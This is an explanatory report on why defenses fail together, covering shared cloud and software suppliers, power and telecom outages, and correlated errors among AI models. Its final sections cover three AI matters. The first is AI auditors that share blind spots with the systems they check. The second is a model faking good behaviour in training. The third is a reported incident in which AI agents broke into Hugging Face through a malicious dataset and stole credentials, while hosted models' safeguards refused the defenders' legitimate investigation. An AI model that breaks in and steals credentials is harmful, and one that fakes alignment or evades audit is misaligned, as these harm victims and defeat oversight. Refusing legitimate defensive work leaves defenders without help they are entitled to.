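An outage during an emergency is very bad luck for any one hotel, but it is close to inevitable for a supplier with enough customers. Suppose that 100,000 organizations send a safety alarm through the same email service, and that each needs its alarm once in ten years. A one-day outage would then block about 27 needed alarms. These inputs are invented, so the estimate is only illustrative, but a supplier with hundreds of millions of users should expect some of its customers to be in an emergency whenever it fails.

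Email and security tools failed together more than once in 2026. TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* describes an outage that hit Outlook, Defender and Purview for about 12 hours after servers in North America stopped processing traffic properly. On August 31, according to the software vendor Messageware, a fault in an authentication setting spread from Exchange to Teams, Purview and Defender's detection service, and full recovery took about 48 hours.

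The three outages had different root causes but the same coupling factor, a set of services built on common infrastructure. Repairing the July defect removes one root cause, but the services still share that infrastructure.

The outages lasted about 84 hours in total, roughly 1% of the year up to the end of November. If email and Defender had each been down 1% of the time independently, they would have been down at the same time for less than an hour. The actual overlap was shorter than 84 hours for some customers, since not every customer lost both services in each outage. Even so, an organization that relies on Microsoft for both would greatly underestimate the risk of losing them at the same time if it treated their failures as independent.

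Some organizations had alternatives. Companies that ran Exchange Server on their own machines kept their email. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, found that firms that supported Microsoft's customers had turned to phone calls, text messages and standby email systems. One sent notices to customers' screens through a separate program, which spared its help desk hundreds of calls. The investment firm William Blair expected customers to reconsider whether the simplicity of using one vendor was worth the risk of a single point of failure.

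Microsoft reportedly declared an internal "code red" and is planning changes so that it can address major outages within an hour (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Declared "Code Red" Alert After Historic Service Outage*). The repairs run into 2027, and some have no date yet.

### The PHP flaws: a shared software component

Organizations can share a dependency without buying from the same company. For example, an estimated 70% of websites, including Wikipedia, use PHP, a free programming language. On October 21, 2026, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported the flaws after audits using OpenAI and Google models.

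Word of the flaws leaked early, and many site operators feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they could be fixed. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers broke into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had seen no reports of mass exploitation by October 26.

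Readers therefore lost some access to two widely used sources of reliable information without any known attack on either. The operators made a reasonable choice, since a hijacked news site or encyclopedia could do more harm than one that is hard to reach for a while. But operators that share a component face that choice in the same week. During an election or an epidemic, an attacker could get part of the benefit of a real attack just by convincing operators that a shared component has a flaw.

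Recovery also works differently in the PHP case than in the others. Microsoft could repair its own servers centrally, but each operator of a PHP site has to install the fix or rely on a hosting company to do it. A large organization may take hours and a neglected site may never be fixed, so the incident has no single end date.

### How concentrated are the suppliers?

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated that Amazon received 29% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. These shares had changed by only a few percentage points over several years, so the 2026 figures are probably similar.

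Suppose a cybersecurity agency, a health agency and a broadcaster each choose a provider independently, with probabilities equal to those shares, and that the rest of the market is too fragmented for them to overlap there. The chance that at least two of them share a provider is about 35%, and the chance that all three do is about 3.5%. In practice, public bodies often buy through joint contracts or copy one another's choices, which would raise both figures.

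Market shares can also leave out important dependencies. Spending on cloud infrastructure does not include Microsoft 365 subscriptions, so those percentages do not cover the market hit by the November outage. An organization could run its main systems at Amazon and still lose its email, device management and part of its security software because of one fault at Microsoft. Measures of the security market would not show this dependency either, because they treat a detector and the email service that carries its alerts as separate products.

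Other dependencies are hard even for the customer to see. In February 2026 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, ran a cleanup program that read an empty value as an instruction to remove every customer address block on its list. The program withdrew about 1,100 blocks before engineers stopped it, and the outage lasted six hours. Haranas cites an analysis by the monitoring firm ThousandEyes, which said customers and service providers might not have recognized Cloudflare as the source.

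Concentration can also help, because a large supplier can afford better security staff than a town council or a small clinic. Moving to such a supplier may lower each customer's chance of failure while raising the chance that many fail together. Which effect matters more depends on S, the extra harm from simultaneous failures in the expected-loss formula.

### Did cyber, health and information defenses fail together?

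The table lists documented effects of each event on the three kinds of defense, or on services that those defenses rely on.

| Event | Cyber defenses | Health | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Intruders reached the email of federal cybersecurity staff | Intrusion at the National Institutes of Health | No known effect |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Falcon crashed the machines it protected | Signs of disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals studied | Sky News off the air for part of a morning |
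| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Defender, Intune and Purview disrupted | Hospitals affected, warning of slower prescriptions | Official email blocked or delayed |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Emergency repairs at exposed sites | No known effect | BBC and Wikimedia limited access |

CrowdStrike is the clearest case of one event reaching all three. The hospital figure comes from researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who scanned hospital networks from outside and published the results in 2025. They could see which systems stopped responding, but not whether patients were harmed. The SolarWinds evidence concerns espionage, and the intrusion at a medical research agency is not evidence that any defense against disease stopped working.

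Most entries in the table concern general services, such as hospitals and broadcasters, and there is much less evidence about specialized defenses. The claim that a similar outage would interrupt the screening of DNA orders or the reporting of a new outbreak is an inference. It is plausible for any laboratory or health department that sends its warnings through Exchange Online, but confirming it would require checking each organization's systems, including its backup channels. The same is true for newsrooms and election offices that use email to check or deny a forged recording.

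The cases are also better evidence that defenses fail together than that failing together makes the harm much worse. No epidemic is known to have spread, and no large disinformation campaign is known to have succeeded, because one of these faults had disabled the defenses against it. Phishing during the Microsoft outage is a small example of attackers exploiting the confusion, and the chlorine injuries show what can happen when a warning system is down during an accident.

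Outages can also cluster by chance. From November 12 to 17, 2026, Microsoft, Workday, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had serious failures. Kerravala found no sign that they were related, and the reported causes ranged from a dormant bug to overloaded routers. Unrelated failures can still strain the same repair crews and leave customers without a fallback, but replacing a shared supplier would not prevent them.

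## What do defenses lose when electricity or telecommunications fail?

A hospital, a cloud company and a newsroom can buy from different suppliers and still depend on the same power grid and telephone network. Data centers need electricity for their servers and cooling, laboratories for their analyzers and freezers, and health departments for the refrigerators that store vaccines. Emergency calls and phone alerts need both electricity and a working network. The grid and the telephone network also depend on each other. Mobile masts run on grid power, and after a blackout, grid operators need telecommunications to coordinate power plants and substations as they come back online.

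### How long backup power lasts

Important sites generally have backup batteries, a diesel generator or both. Batteries take over at once and usually need to last only until the generator starts. The generator then runs until its fuel is gone. Practice varies by country and site.

| Site | Backup | Common duration |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile mast | Batteries | None to several hours |
| Data center | Batteries, then generators | Minutes, then one to three days |
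| Hospital | Generators | One to four days |
| Ordinary vaccine refrigerator | Cold air behind a closed door | A few hours |
| Ice-lined vaccine refrigerator | Ice in the walls | About a day |

Suppose three defenses each have a backup generator with 24 hours of fuel, and each generator independently fails to start 1 time in 50. All three would fail together in 1 of every 125,000 one-hour outages, but in every 30-hour outage without refueling. Backup power therefore makes nearly all short outages harmless, but an outage that outlasts the fuel still disables every site with the same reserve.

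Larger reserves for all three defenses would make such failures rarer. Another option is to divide the same 72 hours of fuel unevenly, giving them 12, 24 and 36 hours. One would then survive a 30-hour outage, but another would fail in any outage longer than 12 hours. This works well if the three are layers against one threat. It works less well if they guard against different threats, because outages of 12 to 24 hours are probably more common than those of 24 to 36 hours, so the uneven division would probably cause more failures in total.

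Refueling can extend any of these reserves, but hospitals, data centers and phone companies all call the same fuel distributors in a regional blackout. Some of those distributors need grid power to run their pumps and a phone network to take orders.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls it Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years. An official panel of 49 experts found no single root cause. The immediate problem was too much voltage, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe.

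A grid controls its voltage partly with equipment that absorbs reactive power, which moves back and forth in an alternating current without doing useful work. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), Spain's voltage control had several weaknesses at once. Wind and solar plants ran at a fixed setting that did not respond to changes in voltage, and some conventional plants gave less support than the rules required. Operators had to manually switch on the reactors that absorb reactive power. At 12:32 about 58% of reactor capacity was connected, and there was no time to add the rest. Spain also allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin before generators' protection systems disconnected them.

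The first large group of generators to disconnect, in Granada, was producing 355 megawatts. Nineteen seconds later, generators producing 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz, and one second after that, another 928 megawatts disconnected across five provinces. Each loss removed more of the equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Within 24 seconds of the Granada loss, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected too.

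Both countries had a defense against grid collapse that automatically cuts off some customers when generation falls short. It worked as designed but could not stop the blackout, because cutting off customers does not lower a voltage that is too high, and tends to raise it by leaving lines lightly loaded.

Restoring the transmission system took almost 12 hours in Portugal, until 00:22 the next morning, and about 15 and a half hours in Spain, until 04:00, according to Power Peak Digest. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had restored 99.95% of demand by 07:00. During restoration, some of the plants meant to restart without outside electricity failed to start, and several local network operators had difficulty communicating with large users, as heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* reports. At least seven people died from indirect effects of the blackout, according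 to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Fumes from emergency generators killed three of them.

The encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* reports that the blackout caused severe difficulties for telecommunications and the emergency services. Kehoe (2025), in *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, compared Portugal's mobile operators and found that strong backup power greatly reduced the effects at one of them, while another with limited backup suffered a widespread collapse. Both faced the same blackout on the same day, so the comparison is good evidence that backup power matters.

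Spain's government responded with a draft decree that it planned to approve by the end of 2026. Operators would have to keep mobile coverage going for four hours for half the population after one year and for three-quarters after three, according to *Óscar López anuncia que el Gobierno obligará a mantener la cobertura móvil* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026). Regional facilities would need 12 hours of backup and national control centers 24. The ministry's earlier *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo del proyecto de real decreto* (2025) estimated the cost to operators at €51–73 million.

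Four hours of backup power would not have been enough in the 2025 outage. Masts with that reserve would have stopped at about 16:30, and by 22:00 the grid operators had reconnected only about half the supply area. A control center with 24 hours of power cannot take a call from someone whose nearest mast has lost power. The rule would still help in shorter outages, and four hours gives people time to call their families, check on neighbors and hear official instructions. After its wildfires, California required 72 hours of backup for mobile service in areas at high risk of fire.

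### The London power fault of October 2026

The Google data center that failed in London on October 20, 2026, had far more protection against power loss than a mobile mast. It had two main power feeds, a standby grid connection, batteries, and diesel generators run by two controllers. Google Cloud (2026) describes in detail how these systems failed to keep the servers running.

Six days earlier, a generator test had revealed a problem on feed B, so technicians opened its circuit breaker to make repairs. Feed A then powered the whole site. At 06:53 an underground cable outside the building failed and cut off feed A. The generators should have started, but the controllers measured the voltage of feed B on the grid side of the open breaker. That side was still live, so they detected a normal supply and never sent the start signal. The batteries were designed to last about five minutes, and by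 07:00 the servers had lost power.

The two controllers were meant to back each other up, but they ran identical logic and read the same sensors, so β was 1 for this fault. Staff then tried to switch the site to another supply remotely, but the same false reading blocked the command. They had to switch to the standby connection manually, and the batteries ran out before they finished.

Power returned to the server halls at 08:20, but most customers did not get normal service back until 13:08. Storage devices that had abruptly lost power had to be checked first, and Google delayed other services to avoid losing data. Work redirected from the zone that lost power had also overloaded two neighboring zones that still had electricity. Microsoft's gateways were overloaded in much the same way three weeks later.

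The Google Cloud outage disrupted card payments and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut and several public-sector websites, according to KSL's *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*. Users also reported trouble with Lloyds, HSBC and the National Health Service in England. User reports that a service is unreachable are much weaker evidence than a hospital's own record of a failed clinical system.

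Google corrected the controllers and began checking other sites with similar designs, where it had also frozen planned maintenance. Staff in London now practice the manual procedure twice every shift. These precautions make sense because other sites could have the same flaw without it showing until a cable fails during repairs.

A data center can also stay down far longer than its power supply. In July 2026, a three-millisecond voltage drop at a site in the Netherlands tripped a protective breaker and led to a cooling failure. Some services were interrupted for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to another incident report from Google Cloud (2026). The voltage drop itself would hardly show up in grid statistics.

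### Drone strikes on data centers

Amazon divides its cloud regions into separate sites called availability zones, so that a fire or power fault at one should not affect the others. In March 2026, drones damaged several sites within a few days. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war* quotes Amazon as saying that drones directly hit two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Iran was attacking targets across the Gulf in retaliation for US and Israeli strikes.

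Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power after drone strikes on its data centers in the UAE and Bahrain. At one of the Emirati sites, the fire department cut the electricity while crews fought the fire, according to Pakistan Today's *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026). Backup generators are of little help when firefighters need the power kept off. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery.

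Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later that month. Amazon repeated its advice that customers move their work elsewhere, according to The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*. Operators who have already copied a defense's data and software to another continent can follow that advice within hours, but those who must by law keep the data in the country may have nowhere to move it. The strikes were apparently the first military action to disrupt a major American company's data center, so there is little history for estimating how often this will happen, and an enemy can choose its targets.

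### When the network fails but the power stays on

Backup batteries and diesel generators don't protect against a fault in the network itself. On January 14, 2026, a software problem at Verizon, one of the three large American mobile operators, left many customers without calls or data for about ten hours. Many phones could still make emergency calls over a competitor's network, but officials in Washington and New York warned that some Verizon customers might have trouble reaching 911.

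Spain had a shorter failure in May 2026, when a fault at Telefónica interrupted the 112 emergency number in several regions. Catalonia was barely affected, and service there was normal again by 11:30 that morning, according to apd.cat's *Telefónica's failure interrupts the state 112 without altering emergency operations in Catalonia* (2026). The planned Spanish decree addresses this weakness separately from the one exposed by the blackout. It would require emergency call centers to have alternative channels, either by using several operators or by combining fixed and mobile lines. Using two operators would add little protection in a blackout if both operators' batteries ran out after four hours.

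Departures across the United States stopped from about 3:30 p.m. until 8:15 p.m. Eastern time on November 13, 2026, when network trouble spread across 17 of the 22 centers that guide aircraft between airports. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's account in Hanson (2026), *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, equipment at sites in Texas and Arkansas sent out roughly 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilized the agency's aging machines. Airlines canceled about 12,462 flights, not all of them because of the ground stop.

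The parties still dispute who was at fault. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by moving a circuit from copper wire to fiber. The manufacturer said earlier that its router worked as the installer had configured it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told senators on December 2 that L3Harris had configured the router in Arkansas wrongly and that monitoring of the network was inadequate, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). Duffy also admitted that the government should have supervised the work better.

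On any of these accounts, a fault at one or two sites affected centers hundreds of miles away because they shared a network. Upgrading that network should make it more reliable in the long run, but the upgrade exposed it to the fault. Aircraft also carry laboratory samples, medicines and specialists, so a stop of several days during an outbreak could slow the response. This stop lasted less than five hours, and there is no evidence that it slowed any outbreak response.

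### Satellite timing

Many networks also depend on time signals from navigation satellites such as GPS. Each satellite carries atomic clocks, which let a cheap receiver on the ground keep time to within a fraction of a microsecond. Mobile operators use the signal to coordinate masts, and grid operators use it to compare measurements from distant substations.

Neighboring 5G masts that share a frequency take turns sending and receiving. Each needs to keep within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference, or their signals interfere. A mast that loses the satellites falls back on its own clock. To stay within the limit for a day, that clock may run fast or slow by no more than

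1.5 microseconds / 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

or about 2 parts in 100 billion. Good rubidium clocks can manage this, while the cheaper quartz clocks at many sites typically last a few hours. The loss of satellite time could therefore disrupt masts hours after the event, much as a blackout does when the batteries run out.

A wrong signal can cause trouble immediately. On January 26, 2016, as the US Air Force retired an old satellite, a software error caused some GPS satellites to broadcast time data that were off by about 13 microseconds, nearly nine times the 5G limit. Companies reported about twelve hours of problems with telecommunications equipment. Backup clocks usually take over when the signal disappears, but this signal was still present. Similarly, the generators in London stayed off because their controllers were still receiving a reading that looked normal.

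### Which defenses keep working?

The table gives rough expectations for typical equipment. They come from how the equipment works, not from records of actual failures.

| Defense | Without grid power | With power but no outside network |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detector on a laptop | Hours, on battery | Blocks known malware but cannot send alerts |
| Remote security monitoring center | Days, on generators | Cannot see its customers' networks |
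| DNA-order screen | Stops once backup runs out, as does the DNA production | Continues if the software and list of dangerous sequences are on site |
| Outbreak laboratory | Days, on generators | Continues testing, but reports arrive late |
| Vaccine stocks | Hours to days | Unaffected, though temperature alarms may not arrive |
| Alerts to mobile phones | Hours, on mast batteries | Stop |
| Broadcast radio | Days, if the transmitter has a generator | Continues if the studio can reach the transmitter |

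A blackout stops some threats along with the defenses. When a computer loses power, its malware detector stops, but so does any malware on it. Likewise, a DNA company without power cannot fill a dangerous order. Losing only the network can be worse. If the company still has power but cannot reach its online screening service, it must either hold its orders or ship them unscreened.

Defenses against biological threats probably lose the most in a blackout of several days, because diseases keep spreading while laboratories use up their fuel and vaccines warm. Backup power also lasts much longer at some sites than at others. A laboratory may have fuel for three days, but it cannot phone its results to a clinic whose phones stopped working after four hours.

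Radio can still carry news and official corrections to people who have lost internet access. During the Iberian blackout, many people followed the news on car radios, according to Ebre Digital, a Catalan news site. Amateur radio operators with batteries or a generator can also talk to each other over long distances without a central network. But people without internet have few ways to check a false report they hear on the radio.

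## Do defenses that use different AI models fail independently?

Many defenses now rely on an AI model to sort security alerts, flag forged images or check the work of other AI systems. To avoid depending on one model, an organization can add a second from another developer, but this protects it only if the two models make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same question in the 1980s, when some hoped that separately written programs would fail independently.

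### Programs written by separate teams

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the majority answer wins. If the teams' mistakes are independent, a wrong majority is very unlikely even with only a few versions. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such mistakes are independent. They had 27 students at two universities, who did not communicate, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They then ran the programs on a million random inputs. Programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

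Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program has a 50% chance of failing on each hard one and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If the failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is 50 times as often. The programmers in this example share no code, teacher or employer, so an inventory of shared components would show no link between their programs.

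Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the general formula to AI models that write, defend and test software. If a(x) and b(x) are the chances that two systems fail on input x, then

P(both fail) = E[a] · E[b] + Cov(a, b)

where E is the average over all inputs. The first term is the result for independent failures. The covariance is positive when the two systems find the same inputs hard, and in the example it is 0.49%. Littlewood and Miller showed that it can also be negative. If one team uses a method that makes different inputs hard, the two programs can fail together less often than independent ones would. A second method may therefore add more protection than a second team using the same method.

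### The same experiment with coding agents

Recruiting 27 programmers is slow and expensive, but AI coding agents can write dozens of versions cheaply. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to 23 models running in five coding tools, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked each model for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening that Knight and Leveson had used.

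The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Within each language, programs failed together on 419 inputs, almost certainly the same ones each time, because the total across all 48 programs was only 429.

Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but when the triangle is long and flat, a smaller circle can enclose it. Agents made this mistake in all three languages and with several tools. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools, so changing the tool helped only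 a little.

Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. In 68% of the possible trios, the majority never failed. In almost all the others, it failed on about 419 inputs, because at least two of the three programs contained the geometry mistake. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no trio failed on more than 419. Voting therefore protected well against one bad program, but not against a mistake that two of the three shared.

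The experiment covers one task and one attempt for each combination, and another run would give different counts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which have successors. Ghanem cites a second repetition from 2026 that also found substantial joint failure.

### How often do different models give the same wrong answer?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard of 71 models, where questions had three wrong options, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

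On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5 points more often. On the second, a shared developer and a shared architecture each added about 7 points. If accuracy affects agreement among security tools as it did on the first leaderboard, the best models, which defenders would naturally choose, are also the hardest to diversify.

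Models from different companies can still fail in the same way. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the models. A buyer who paired them for safety would have gained almost no extra protection.

Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key. When the key is wrong, the test counts models that agree on the right answer as sharing an error. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often both models are wrong. Two very accurate models could give the same wrong answer every time they both err and still very rarely fail together.

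Models seem to be even less independent at forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events whose outcomes were already public. A model's error is its forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. By the formula for the effective number, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

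However, this measure can overstate shared mistakes, because both errors depend on the same outcome. If events each have a 30% chance of happening and two forecasters each say 10% or 50% at random, their misjudgments are independent, but their errors on Spiro's definition have a correlation of 0.84. A correlation of 0.77 could therefore arise without any common flaw in the models. Spiro compares it with typical values of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, which is fair only if those figures use the same measure on similar questions.

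All three models overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7–14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common flaw. Some outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. When Spiro removed the 27% of questions where this seemed most likely, the average correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78.

Copies of a single model add less independent judgment than their number suggests. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, making the ten equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Their market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy working alone, a difference within the margin of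 error. Increasing the number of copies from ten to forty also did not improve the results.

Mixing models helped. Four small models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.40, and ten forecasters with that correlation would be about as useful as 2.2 independent ones. The questions came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, which may have raised all these correlations, because models learn from text in which people repeat the misconceptions.

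### Why models from different developers agree

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar AI models. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish two reasons why several models trained on the same data might all get a case wrong. Sometimes the error comes from chance in training, and retraining on the same data may produce a model without it. In other cases, the data lack the information a model needs to get the case right.

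If a rare kind of attack makes up 1 in 10,000 cases, a training set of 10,000 randomly chosen cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Ten companies that each trained a detector on that set could then all miss the attack, however carefully they worked. With five times as much data, the chance of having no example falls to 0.7%.

Developers of large language models train on much of the same public text, so, as Ghanem points out, choosing another vendor usually changes the training procedure but not the public data. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar training on human preferences and similar architecture as possible causes of the forecasting result, but could not separate the three. Kim and colleagues' analysis shows which features correlate with agreement, but does not prove that those features cause it. Questions that are hard for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's theory,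 could produce some of the agreement even between models with nothing in common.

Begin and colleagues isolated one cause, preference training, which adjusts a model toward the kind of answers that people, or a program standing in for them, prefer. They compared versions of the same model before and after this training. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 0.47 to 0.75 for one with 70 billion. This explains much of why copies of one model make the same errors, but not why models from different developers do, because each comparison was between copies of a single model.

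All the language models in these forecasting and multiple-choice studies are now at least a generation old. Ghanem cites Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, so newer models may agree more. Better models also make fewer errors, and 27 of the 48 programs in the coding experiment, including all 11 written with Codex, never failed. Joint failures could therefore become rarer even as the correlation rises, just as β can rise when a hospital's defenses improve. Finding out whether two models are different enough for a given job requires testing their outputs, because knowing who made them is not enough.

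### AI systems that audit other AI systems

Correlated errors matter when one AI system checks another. Kim and colleagues used accurate models to grade other models' answers, and found that the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. The graders accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. Security reviews may have the same weakness. Ghanem describes an analysis of about 331,000 computer programs written by nine models, which found that at least 62% had security flaws and that every model made broadly the same errors. A reviewer built on a similar model might overlook those flaws, though Ghanem notes that nobody has yet measured such joint failures across writing, defending and testing code.

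*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) estimates that when an AI auditor and the system it audits are built on models from different developers, nearly half of each one's misses are shared (a beta factor, β, of about 0.46). That is about nine times the top of the 0.005–0.05 range the paper cites from IEC 61508 for diverse programmable electronics.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated this β rather than measuring it in an actual audit. They started from another study's finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. The formula for the effective number of votes converts that into a correlation of 0.44. To get β from this correlation, they assumed that an auditor misses 10% of faults and used the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause defeats every reviewer at once.

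The assumed 10% miss rate hardly affects the result, since the same calculation gives a β of 0.44 at 1% and 0.53 at 30%. The number of votes matters more, and a panel worth three votes instead of two would imply a β of about 0.27. The largest uncertainty is whether judges that rate a model's text behave like auditors that look for faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander call this transfer indicative only.

The all-or-nothing assumption also makes 0.46 an upper bound. The judge data fit equally well if faults instead range gradually from easy to hard, with none certain to defeat every reviewer. The two assumptions give identical results for one or two reviewers, so data on pairs of reviewers cannot show which is right. With nine reviewers, the chance that all of them miss a fault is 4.6% under the all-or-nothing assumption and 0.9% under the gradual one, a difference that matters to anyone deciding whether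 a large panel is worth the cost.

Each row of the table shows what share of the audited system's missed faults a single auditor would catch under the model, if the system and the auditor each miss 10% of faults overall.

| Auditor | β | Basis for β | Missed faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | By definition | 90% |
| Several developers' models plus a rule-based check | 0.05 | Assumed | 86% |
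| A different developer's model | 0.46 | Derived from the judge panel | 51% |
| Another version of the same model | 0.70 | Assumed | 29% |
| The same model | 0.90 | Assumed | 10% |

Three of these values are assumptions, so the order of the rows is more reliable than the percentages. An auditor from a different developer catches about half of what the first system missed. This is much better than the same model checking itself, but much worse than a buyer might expect.

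Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is a check that uses no trained model, such as a program that matches each invoice to an order and a delivery. In biosecurity, a similar check could compare DNA orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences, alongside an AI model that predicts what a sequence does. Such checks find only what they were written to find, and they can fail together with the AI model if both read the same corrupted records.

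The methods that developers combine to make a single model safe can also fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, assessed seven techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that learns early in training to fake good behavior. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one all fit easily into current practice, but they have almost the same weaknesses. Two other techniques complement each other. Having AI systems debate in front of a human judge might expose early deception, while adjusting a model's internal representations avoids most of the weaknesses of debate. All but one of the techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training and dangerously in new situations. Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument, not experiment, and did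 not estimate how likely any of the conditions is.

### When a model refuses to help

Defenses that use AI can also fail because the model becomes unavailable. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. In July 2026, the security team at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, could not use leading models because the models' safeguards blocked its work.

AI agents broke into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI later revealed its own models were involved. The security team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze, and first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The team had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the services'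 safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, and did in hours what would usually take days.

This kind of failure would be easy to miss. A security team that tests a model on harmless examples will find that it works, and the model may refuse only when the team submits material from a real attack. Similarly, the generators' governors became sluggish in extreme cold, when the plant was most likely to need the generators. Adding a second hosted model may not help, because developers restrict similar requests. Hugging Face refers to the safeguards of "providers", in the plural. If one campaign hit fifty companies, their investigators could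 all face the same restrictions in the same week. Laboratories might have a similar problem if they ask a model about a dangerous pathogen during an outbreak, since developers restrict that subject too.

Some people took the incident as an argument against safeguards. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, as saying that the guardrails "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a company under attack cannot risk relying on tools that flag its account or refuse to examine malicious code.

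There is also a good case for keeping these filters. An attacker could submit the same code as an investigator and claim to be one, so a filter that accepts such claims would not stop attackers. OpenAI concluded in its technical report on the incident that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe, so the kind of filter that hindered the defenders might have exposed the attackers. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

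How much the safeguards achieve depends partly on what attackers can get elsewhere. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety filters removed. Forlini cites a report that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two leading American models. As open models catch up, safeguards on models offered through a company's service stop fewer skilled attackers but inconvenience defenders just as much. The safeguards would still hinder attackers who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves, and they let a company notice suspicious customers and close their accounts.

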